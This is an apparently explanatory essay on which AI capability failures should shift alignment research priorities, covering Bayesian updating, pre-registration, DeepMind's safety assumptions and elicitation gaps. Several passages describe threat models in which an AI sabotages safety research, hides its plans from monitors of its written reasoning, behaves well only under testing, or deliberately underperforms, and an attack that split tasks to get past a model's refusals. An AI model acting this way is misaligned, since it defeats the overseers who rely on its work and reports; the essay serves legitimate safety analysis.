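# Which capability failures should change alignment research priorities, and how to commit in advance

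## What a capability failure is, and why to decide beforehand what it would mean

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as the systems become more capable. Some researchers study the internal workings of neural networks, the trained mathematical structures behind present systems, to learn how a model arrives at its answers. Others design training methods that reward honesty, or look for ways for people to check work they could not have done themselves. Still others assume that some models will have bad aims, and build monitoring and restrictions to contain them. Money, computing power and experienced people are scarce, so everyone in the field has to choose among these approaches.

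Most of these choices start from a threat model, which is a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm, including the steps and abilities required. In one familiar threat model, a system behaves well while its developers are testing it and pursues other aims once they put it to use. This threat model depends on three premises, which are that the system can tell a test from real use, keep to a plan over a long period, and hide the plan from the people who read its output. If any of these is false, the threat model fails, at least in that form. Lines of research have premises too. For example, monitoring a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering relies on the model being unable to do the dangerous part of the work without writing it down.

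Alignment research priorities depend on beliefs about what AI systems can do now and what they will be able to do in a few years, so evidence about capabilities should influence those priorities. Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model that completes a task has usually shown that it can do it, but when a model fails, the cause may be the model itself, how its developers trained it, or how someone tested it.

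### Three kinds of failure

A capability failure is an observation that an AI system cannot do something, or is not improving at it as expected. The following invented cases illustrate the three main kinds.

A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of progress on a stated measure. For example, the best models might gain ten points a year on a hundred-point translation test for four years, reach 60, and then gain one point a year for the next three. If they had instead stopped at 98, they would have had almost no points left to gain, and the flat scores would be little evidence of whether translation was still getting better.

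A generalization failure occurs when a model does not apply what it learned in training to cases that differ from the ones it trained on. For example, a model trained to add numbers of up to five digits might add those without error but make mistakes on eight-digit numbers, whereas a person who understood the method could add both.

An elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model does on a test and how well it could do with better elicitation. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, extra computing time and further training that testers use to get a model's best performance. For example, one tester asks a model to repair faulty programs, allows one attempt at each and doesn't let it run the code, and it repairs 20% of them. Another tester lets the same model run the code and try ten times, and it repairs 60%. The first test missed at least 40 percentage points of the model's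 ability. This is a fault of the test, but anyone who has seen only the first result will take it for a limit of the model.

The consequences for research depend on why the model failed. A real plateau is evidence about how much time remains before a dangerous ability arrives. A generalization failure affects where a threat model applies, since a system that is competent only in familiar surroundings may still be dangerous there. An elicitation gap should lower confidence in the tester's other reports of inability, but it is no reason to worry less about the model. Before shelving a project because "the models can't do it," a researcher needs to know which of these explains the failure.

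### How far an observation should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. In its simplest form it works with odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. If the ratio is 1, the observation gives no reason to shift belief between the two, however striking it looks.

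Suppose a researcher gives a 40% probability, or odds of 2:3, to the "stall hypothesis" that models of the current design will stay unable to carry out month-long projects on their own for the next three years. The newest model then fails a test made up of week-long projects. The test was hasty and used poor tools, so she estimates that the model had a 60% chance of failing even if the hypothesis is false, compared with 90% if it is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises her odds from 2:3 to 1:1 and her probability from 40% to 50%.

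Now suppose the testers had spent weeks on elicitation, so that a model on its way to month-long projects would have only a 15% chance of failing. The same failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.15 = 6, which brings the odds to 4 to 1 and raises the probability of the stall hypothesis to 80%. The model and the headline are the same in both cases, but the probability of failure if the stall hypothesis is wrong is different, and people who report a failure very often leave that figure out.

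### Why expected updates cancel out

The researcher could have done this arithmetic before the careful test. The overall chance of a failure was 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 45%, and a failure would raise her estimate to 80%. The chance of a success was 55%, and a success would lower her estimate to about 7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 7.3% = 40%, which is the estimate she started with.

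This holds in general. If H is a hypothesis and E a possible observation, the laws of probability require that

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given that E occurs. The left side is the present belief and the right side is the average of the possible future ones. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, draws the consequence that nobody can devise a plan of inquiry which will, on average, raise their confidence in a fixed claim. If one result would count in favour, its absence has to count against. The essay's example comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. A wicked life proved a woman's guilt, and so did a virtuous one, since witches dissemble. If she was afraid in prison she was guilty, and if she was calm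 she was guilty. Anyone who watched a single trial heard only one branch of the argument, and it may have sounded reasonable. Spee had heard them all.

People on both sides of arguments about AI can interpret any test result as support for their view. A sceptic may treat every failed test as proof of a deep limit and every passed one as memorization. Someone worried about AI may treat a pass as a warning and a failure as a sign that the model is hiding its ability. Each interpretation is sometimes correct, but someone who always interprets passes and failures this way can't learn anything from the test.

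The rule requires only that the average expected change be zero, so a good reasoner can still predict the direction in which new evidence will probably move them. Many people misunderstand this, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He imagines someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6, then a future model, will be frighteningly capable. This person puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, which makes 42% overall. They should therefore expect an 80% chance of rising 8 points and a 20% chance of falling 32 points, which average to zero.

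It follows that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for a claim will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. (If a belief p had a chance q of growing x times, those cases alone would contribute q × x × p to the average future belief, which can't exceed p, so q can be at most 1/x.) Carlsmith found that his own estimates fit poorly with this constraint. In 2021 he had put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that once such systems existed, he would be about 92% sure that things would go well. On reflection he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe. He thinks distant events feel abstract, so people's current estimates leave out reactions they could have foreseen.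 The same constraint applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99% certain of catastrophe should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

Some people can reasonably expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an example in which a traveller in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall, if there is one, will be deadly. If there is no waterfall, the traveller will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. The traveller's risk of death is 8% now, but it will probably rise to 10% in a mile, because there will probably be no sign. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and catastrophe unlikely may raise their estimate of the risk as AI advances, but only as far as their earlier probabilities allow.

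A researcher who is confident that progress will continue should expect most years to strengthen that belief slightly, with a small chance each year of a capability failure that weakens it a lot. That large change in belief is the one to prepare for, because it would redirect work and because the researcher will be most reluctant to make it.

The rule leaves the number and size of the movements open. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, models a belief that starts at 50% and moves one point up or down until it reaches certainty. On average this takes 50², or 2,500, steps, which over ten years is four or five a week. Commenters objected that evidence arrives in bursts. One pointed out that if nothing were learned until the catastrophe happened or the ten years ran out, the typical weekly change would be about a tenth of a point. Kwa's broader point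 still holds, since evidence about AI does arrive between the start and the end, and good forecasters do make many small revisions. But a research group cannot reorganize itself every week, so in its commitments it has to name observations large enough to justify changing course, and let the smaller ones accumulate in its estimates.

Carlsmith also warns against taking the arithmetic too seriously. People do not have a complete set of probabilities about their own future opinions, and an old estimate may have been a mistake. If it was, it is better to admit the error than to stay near the old number to look consistent.

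### Why the interpretation has to come first

This assumes that the researcher settled her likelihoods, the 90% and the 15%, before she knew the result. They are hard to recover afterwards because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as having been more probable than it seemed beforehand. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reproduced the effect both within the same people over time and between groups. It also found that participants gave lower estimates when they were told to judge in foresight after being told to judge in hindsight, so people can set aside some of what they know. But according to the review of the field in *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* (2025), researchers who attribute the bias to automatic memory processes hold that it persists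 even in people who know about it and try to resist it. If the researcher records her likelihoods in a dated note before the result, she doesn't have to rely on resisting the bias.

People can also reinterpret the result. If a model fails the week-long projects, a researcher whose programme depends on the ability can answer that the prompts were poor, that the model underperformed on purpose, or that its successor will manage. If the model passes, a sceptic can answer that similar projects were in the training data, or that week-long projects were never the real question. Any of these explanations may be true, and some are worth checking, but they are all easy to come up with once the result is known.

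The philosopher Karl Popper made this the centre of his account of science. *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1962) contrasts Einstein's theory of gravitation, which ruled out certain results that everyone before Einstein would have expected, with the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler, which seemed to fit any human behaviour. Astrologers avoided refutation by making predictions so vague that they could hardly fail. Followers of Marx, Popper thought, had testable predictions but reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence when those predictions went wrong. His remedy was that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", meaning that the parties must agree which observable situations would refute the theory.

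Popper's idea of a risky prediction has a close counterpart in the likelihood ratio. A prediction is risky if it would be unlikely to succeed were the theory false. Popper held that a failed prediction contradicts the theory, although he granted that any observation may itself be mistaken, whereas a Bayesian lowers the theory's probability by a calculable amount. Imre Lakatos, a later philosopher of science, thought that researchers may reasonably shield a young theory for some time. Someone planning alignment research can draw on both Popper and the Bayesian by writing down in advance which results would count as evidence and how much each would count.

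Medicine and psychology have tried something similar on a large scale through pre-registration, the practice of publishing a prediction, its measure and its interpretation before the result is known. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had registered its outcomes in advance, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, all registered, 2 (8%) did. In 12 of those 25, the investigators found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which they might have presented as the main result without registration. Because the comparison is between two periods, other changes could have contributed, though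 the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared a sample of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, a format in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides on publication before anyone has results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. The effect can nearly vanish when nobody checks the plan. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) found that 45% of preregistered studies in sports science fully supported their hypotheses, compared with 56% of the others, a difference they rate as negligible. Of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 had registered a different one or none at all. Reviewing the plan beforehand also lets supporters and opponents of a theory agree on a fair test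 while neither side knows who will win, which leaves the losers less room to dismiss the test (*How can we make sound replication decisions?*, 2025).

### How quickly a list of inabilities ages

AI researchers have an added reason to write down their judgments early and date them, because AI capabilities can change within months. In May 2026 a language model settled a fairly well-known open problem for the first time, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, so a claim written in April that AI could not do this was out of date by the end of May. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, and in October it released about 700 further results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which dates from 1859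 and bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

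The reactions to the proof also show that naming an event in advance helps little unless people also say what it would mean. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether advanced superintelligence was beginning. Yudkowsky wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had singled out in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Williams raises another possibility: the ability may not reach far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and a model that solves the hardest problems there might still struggle to plan a wedding. Both readings accept the proof but differ over what it implies for abilities outside mathematics, which most threat models depend on.

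## Stating which capabilities a threat model and a research programme depend on

Whether an AI system can prove the Riemann hypothesis matters a great deal to a threat model in which a system discovers new mathematics and uses it to break encryption. It matters much less to one in which a system gains power by persuading officials, which takes other abilities. Researchers need to list the abilities a piece of research assumes before they can say what a success or failure means for it.

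### From a threat model to its premises

Suppose that a company hands most of its safety research to an AI system, and the system sabotages the work so that its successor ends up with aims nobody intended. At least five premises have to hold:

1. The system is good enough at research for the company to rely on it.
2. It has a lasting aim that conflicts with the company's.
3. It knows which errors human reviewers are likely to miss.
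4. It can plan those errors without writing the plan where people can read it.
5. No later check, such as repeating the experiments, exposes the errors in time.

Each premise should be narrow enough for a single test to count against it. "The system is deceptive" is too broad, because a model might be able to predict which errors reviewers miss and still be unable to plan such errors without writing the plan down.

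All five premises on the list must be true for the threat model to hold, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But they are probably not independent, since a system that is good at one kind of concealment is likely to be good at others. If the premises were either all true or all false together, the chance would be 70%. Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of premises without allowing for this correlation can make a threat look much less likely than it is.

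The next step is to ask whether each research project would still be worth doing if one premise were false. Monitoring models' written reasoning would lose most of its value if evidence showed that they can plan sabotage without writing it down. Searching the network's internals for a hidden aim requires that such an aim exists and leaves a pattern the tools can find. Repeating a sample of the system's experiments requires neither, and would also catch honest mistakes. For this threat model, though, all three projects assume that the company relies on AI for its research. If AI systems turned out to be too poor at research for that, all three would lose their purpose, so this shared premise deserves the most careful testing.

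### The assumptions Google DeepMind has published

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published the premises of its own safety plan. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, want to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). For illustration they imagine a system that does as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They make five assumptions:

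1. Developers will go on building the leading systems in the current way, which combines growing computing power and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. Safety methods should therefore fit into current development.
2. AI ability will not stop at the level of the most capable people. People alone will then be unable to judge the work of AI systems, so the plan uses AI to help oversee AI, an approach known as amplified oversight.
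3. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and 2030 is plausible. The plan concentrates on methods that a company could apply at short notice.
4. AI systems that automate research could speed up AI progress in a feedback loop. Safety researchers would then have little time to react, and would have to hand much of their own work to AI.
5. General ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. Developers can therefore test their safety methods on each generation of models and leave more distant dangers for later.

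They spell out the consequences of failure most fully for the first assumption, which could fail in two ways. Progress might slow drastically before AI becomes capable of severe harm. Much of the research would lose its relevance, but the plan would fail "relatively gracefully" because there would be less harm to prevent. Or a different way of building AI might replace the current one. Many of the plans would no longer fit, and the company would have to rethink its approach from the beginning. A research group should respond to these two cases in nearly opposite ways, but a report that "the current paradigm has failed" could describe either.

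For the other assumptions, Shah and colleagues mostly explain what follows if they are true, so the consequences of their being false have to be inferred. If AI did stop at human level, human reviewers could follow its reasoning, though they would still struggle with the speed and number of the systems. If AGI were clearly decades away, there would be less reason to leave out slow, foundational research. A failure of the smooth progress assumption would be the hardest to accommodate. Shah and colleagues accept some surprises, provided that they are rare, confined to narrow skills, and don't take a model from incapable to reliable in one step. Beyond that, they write, protecting against every possible jump becomes impractical. They searched the literature for tasks on which models had gone from chance to above 90% and found only a few, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems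 and GPT-4 on a reasoning test called Hindsight Neglect. Each of these two jumps followed a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training computation. They acknowledge that this evidence is limited because many of the studies kept the models' tools and prompts fixed. A better technique that outsiders discover after a model's release could still produce a jump.

The assumption about acceleration comes closest to a number that someone could measure. Shah and colleagues use a model from economics in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort going into it:

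(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much progress speeds up when effort grows, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort would rise in step with A, and the equation would become

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth is then faster than exponential if λ/β is greater than 1. The best data come from chess software, for which one group of economists estimated the ratio at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be on either side of 1. The median estimates for four other fields were above 1, but too uncertain to show that the ratio exceeds 1 in those fields. The model also ignores the computing power that experiments use, which would slow the loop, and the growth of the stock of computers, which would speed it up. The evidence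 leaves acceleration plausible, which is all the plan requires. A firm estimate well below 1 would be a reason to prepare less for it.

The plan also depends on premises outside the list of five. Its protection against misuse depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in leading models from large developers, which can restrict access to them. If the abilities came from combining several components that anyone could copy, safeguards on one component would achieve little. The plan also leaves out goal drift, in which a system's aims change because of what it learns while in use. Shah and colleagues omit it because the models of early 2025 learned too little in use for drift to be a serious danger, and they advise continuing to monitor that ability.

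This last premise is that models lack an ability, so progress would undermine it, whereas capability failures would undermine most of the others. Experts disagree about how long it will hold. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck that nobody would remove within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

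### If the first dangerous AI is not a language model

Much current safety research studies large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text and then trained further. This research relies on the assumption that the first AI system able to cause a catastrophe will resemble an LLM, and this is its hardest assumption to test.

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) expects some other kind of system, not LLMs, to reach "transformative AI", which would radically change the world. In June 2026 he added a note regretting the word "plateau". He thinks LLMs may improve indefinitely at some things and always be bad at others that transformative AI requires. Chess programs, for example, keep improving at chess but are not going to take over the world. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia,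 a chess program would level off at 50% even as its chess improved. LLMs could therefore fall short of transformative AI without any slowdown on tests of what they do well.

Byrnes is annoyed by people who conclude that AI is safe because LLMs won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The case for worrying about AI is older than LLMs, and he would be slightly less worried if he thought LLMs were enough. One of his examples is Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin agreed that AGI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that giving it human values would be difficult. She denied only that it would arrive soon and through larger LLMs. Byrnes thought she should have chosen another title. He also doesn't think the failure of LLMs would guarantee decades of safety, because researchers could invent, refine and scale up another technique in 10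 or 20 years.

Whether a policy helps can also depend on whether dangerous AI will come from LLMs. In 2023 a campaign called for a pause in training the largest models. Byrnes thought a pause was probably good if dangerous AI would come from LLMs, and probably counterproductive otherwise, because researchers who could not build bigger models would put more effort into finding better algorithms.

His essay leaves out his reasons for expecting LLMs to fall short because those reasons, if right, might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. When a commenter asked how well his view had predicted GPT-4, he answered that his forecasting record was "basically nonexistent". The essay therefore gives readers little reason to raise their probability that LLMs will fall short, but it makes a good case that most of the danger would remain if they did.

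Another commenter pointed out that "LLMs will never get there" could mean several things. It could mean only that a larger copy of the present design will fail. It could mean that the transformer, the type of network behind present LLMs, will fail if trained only to predict text, but might succeed with other training. Or it could mean that language models built on the transformer will fail, but one with another design or training process might succeed. Each version would justify different research. Byrnes has since said that he includes LLMs with much more reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks with checkable answers, which makes his claim bolder and easier to refute.

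DeepMind's first assumption is about learning and search, and does not mention language. The system Byrnes expects would fit this assumption, because it would learn a model of the world from experience and use it to plan. Byrnes could therefore be right about LLMs and DeepMind's assumption could still hold, although parts of DeepMind's plan, such as reading a model's explanations of its own actions, would work less well.

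### How much of the research would transfer

Defenders of LLM research reply that much of it would be useful anyway, because researchers could repeat many of the experiments on the new system, and well-behaved LLMs could help people build and oversee it. How convincing this is depends on the kind of research.

Behavioural evaluations measure only what a system does, so testers could run them almost unchanged on another kind of AI, but the scores might not mean the same thing. A questionnaire that reliably identifies LLMs that flatter their users might predict nothing about a system that learned differently. Testers would have to check the scores against the new system's behaviour in real use before trusting them, and they would have few safe opportunities to do this for the most dangerous behaviour.

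Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, may carry over to systems other than LLMs better than one might expect. One of its main methods breaks a network's activity into many components, of which only a few are active at a time, and works out what each responds to. Defenders argue that this sparsity has more to do with the world than with LLMs, since any general system needs only a small part of its knowledge for a given task. They also suggest that different systems that learn about the same world will form similar internal concepts, so researchers could translate concepts from a familiar network to a new one. The first argument makes it likely that useful components exist, but doesn't show that present tools would find them. The second is a hypothesis, and it is weakest for a system that learned from its own actions and read very little human writing.

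A training experiment's design carries over to other systems more than its results do. For example, researchers have trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged other teams to discover it. They have also given models tasks on which cheating was possible, to see whether a model that learned to cheat would misbehave elsewhere. They could repeat both experiments on any system they could train, but they would need new results.

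Work on written reasoning transfers worst, because nobody can monitor a chain of thought in a system that doesn't use natural language (Grace Kind, *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?*, 2025). Kind also describes a failure to transfer that has already happened with an LLM. In a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, the attackers divided their operation into small tasks that looked innocent and had Claude carry them out without revealing their purpose. The model's training to refuse harmful requests did not make the larger system built around it safe. This case is stronger evidence than an argument about future designs, and it suggests that architecture is not the only limit on transfer.

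The defenders also assume that the new system will be trainable for specific purposes and not vastly superhuman, and that safety researchers will be able to experiment on it. Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that researchers will have access. He thinks that with better algorithms, transformative AI might need no more computing power than GPT-4 did, and perhaps far less. A small group could then build it without telling anyone. He also expects LLMs always to be worse than people at inventing a new kind of AI. The Riemann proof counts against any general claim that LLMs can't contribute to original research, but it is weaker evidence against Byrnes's narrower claim, because a computer can check a proof and there is no comparable check on a design for a new kind of AI.

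Transfer matters so much to the choice of projects because work that transfers poorly loses more of its value when LLMs become less likely to be the first dangerous AI. Let p be the probability that the first dangerous AI is an LLM, and t the share of a project's value that would survive if it were not. On average, the project keeps p + (1 − p) × t of its value. Suppose that t is 0.1 for work on written reasoning and 0.7 for behavioural evaluations. If p is 50%, the first keeps 55% of its value and the second keeps 85%. If new evidence lowers p to 20%, the first keeps 28% and the second 76%. These numbers are invented, but a group that has estimated its own will know which projects to reconsider if LLMs prove less capable than expected.

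Byrnes noticed in 2023 that people in AI safety who gave a probability of 50% or more to a kind of AI other than LLMs often talked and worked as if LLMs were certain. They may have had a good reason, since the LLM scenario is more urgent and easier to work on. Or they may not have believed their own numbers. A group that writes its estimates of p and t next to its budget will find it harder to mistake one of these explanations for the other.

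### When a failure raises the risk

The sign of a capability failure is whether it raises or lowers a risk. A missing skill lowers the risk if a threat model depends on that skill, and raises it if a safeguard does. A threat model and a safeguard can depend on the same skill. For example, an AI system that can't find subtle flaws in computer code will be bad at both sabotage and monitoring other systems' code.

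The dangers that Shah and colleagues categorise depend on capabilities in different ways. In misuse, a person directs the system to cause harm, so a system that is too weak to help poses little danger. Mistakes can happen because a system isn't capable enough. In their example, an AI system running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes a power cut because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. A more capable system might have known, and Shah and colleagues include better capabilities among the remedies.

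Generalization failures are easy to misjudge, because either a skill or an aim can fail to carry over. A model that learned to negotiate honestly in English might negotiate badly in Korean. Its skill has then failed to generalize, which makes it less useful to everyone, including anyone who wants to use it for fraud. If it instead negotiates brilliantly in Korean but lies, its skill has generalized but its honesty has not. This is one form of goal misgeneralization, in which a system that behaved as intended in training pursues something else in unfamiliar situations. If a summary reports only "poor generalization", readers can't tell which kind of failure occurred, or whether the result is good or bad news.

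If LLMs fall short, the danger will probably arrive later, but it may also be worse. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* argues that LLMs are a fortunate kind of AI to have because they learn to speak and absorb human knowledge and values long before they could take over, people can ask them for help with their alignment, and their need for computing power limits how fast they develop. A system can know human values without sharing them, so the argument is only partly reassuring. But being able to talk to the system is a real advantage that another design might lack.

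The following table applies this to six premises. The last column assumes that testers have already ruled out a faulty test.

| Premise | Failure that would strike it | Sign | Research affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods will keep producing more capable AI | Broad measures of ability stay flat for years despite growing investment | Lowers near-term risk | Methods for use at short notice become less urgent; slow foundational work gains |
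| The first dangerous AI will be an LLM | LLMs keep failing at an essential skill that another design acquires | Lowers risk from LLMs; may raise it later | Work on written reasoning loses most; evaluations need fresh checks |
| Models will learn enough in use for their aims to change | Models keep losing what they learned once a task ends | Lowers risk | Work on goal drift can wait |
| Models can plan harm without writing the plan down | Models fail at hard planning whenever they can't write out their reasoning | Lowers risk | Monitoring of written reasoning gains |
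| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations | A model stays competent in unfamiliar cases but pursues another aim | Raises risk | Wider training, interpretability and monitoring gain; tests on familiar cases count for less |
| AI can help people oversee more capable AI | AI reviewers miss serious flaws that experts find later | Raises risk | Amplified oversight needs new methods; restrictions on what AI systems may do gain |

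### Load-bearing assumptions, signposts and hedges

RAND, an American research institute, developed a planning method for the US Army that uses lists like this one. The Army wanted to plan up to 30 years ahead, and extrapolating from trends worked badly when the future was so uncertain. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) instead starts from an existing plan and identifies its important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name calls them load-bearing. Planners then identify which of these are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could overturn them within the period of the plan.

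The Army's draft concept for future warfare assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. That assumption was not load-bearing, because the Army would have operated in much the same way alone. The concept also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it would have had serious problems if they were not. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the nine they give as examples, they thought only the implicit ones were arguably important.

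To find a plan's implicit assumptions, they advise looking at its choices and asking what would have to be true for each to be correct. Statements about quality are little help, since no army would choose to train bad soldiers. Similarly, we can learn a good deal about a laboratory's premises from its decision to spend half its budget on written reasoning, but nothing from its promise to do rigorous research.

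For each vulnerable assumption, planners then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less secure. A shaping action tries to make the assumption hold, or to make it fail if that would be better. A hedging action prepares the organization in case the assumption fails. Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term result can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. That is weak evidence, since planners may enjoy an exercise that doesn't improve their plans. But the method requires few resources, and its main product is a list that outsiders can criticize.

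DeepMind advises continuing to monitor how well models learn in use, but this is only part of a signpost because it doesn't say what level would change the plan. A complete signpost might be that a model learns an unfamiliar computer game within 100 attempts and still plays it well a week later, with no further training by its developer. Dewar and colleagues also warn that a signpost must not be the product of deliberate deception. They were thinking of foreign armies, but a model that hides its abilities would cause the same problem.

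The premise that dangerous AI will be an LLM could prove false. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the search for systems that can learn from little experience. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for other designs for decades. A safety group has little influence over which design wins. It has more influence over a related premise, that people can read a model's reasoning, because it can press developers to keep that reasoning in ordinary language even if performance suffers somewhat.

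Dewar and colleagues recommend finding a hedge by imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed and asking what the organization would wish it had done. A group that studies LLMs might imagine that in 2029 a small company announces a powerful system that learned mostly by acting in simulated worlds and has no written reasoning to monitor. The group would wish it had tried its evaluations and interpretability tools on a similar system. It can start now by repeating its two or three most important experiments on a small agent of that kind and recording which results change. This might take one researcher a few months a year, and it would give the group a measurement of how well its results transfer, instead of a guess.

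## Checking that a failure is real: weak testing and deliberate underperformance

Once a group has listed the premises behind its work, it will eventually hear that a model has failed at something one of those premises requires. That result comes from one set of testers, but the premise is about what the model could do for anyone, including people with more time, better software and a stronger motive.

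*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit it, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but handing it a French-English dictionary is not. One successful prompt can therefore prove that a model has a capability, but a better prompt might exist however many have failed. The definition leaves out tools and further training, which many threat models have to include because people who misuse a model can add them.

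Safety plans that rely on testing often don't address whether a model's failure is real. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that developers implicitly treat a model as safe when evaluators can't get it to do well on test tasks, and they want developers to state and defend that assumption. They think developers can defend it when the danger is misuse, since evaluators can give themselves advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version without safety training. If the danger is a system acting on its own, evaluators have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to show that evaluators have done so.

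### How much the test conditions change the score

The most systematic recent measurements of elicitation gaps come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and cover the number of attempts and computing time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They allowed each run between 5 and 30 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half the runs it learned whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

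| Tasks | Larger token budget than the usual published limit | Repeated submissions instead of one | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
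| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

These gains overlap, so they can't be added together. In the last column, the total number of tokens stays the same, and a task counts as solved if any of the ten runs solves it.

On HealthBench, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million barely improved the models' results, but letting them answer again raised the success rate by 14 points. A tester who varied only the budget might have wrongly concluded that the models had reached their limit. However, McFadyen and colleagues score each run by its best answer, and the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so the extra ability is useful only to someone who can recognize the good answer.

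The size of a gap also depends on the token budget at which measurement starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two sets of software tasks, far more than in the table. That figure starts from a budget of 1 million tokens, while the table starts from the largest published budgets, about 7 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the gain had already occurred by then.

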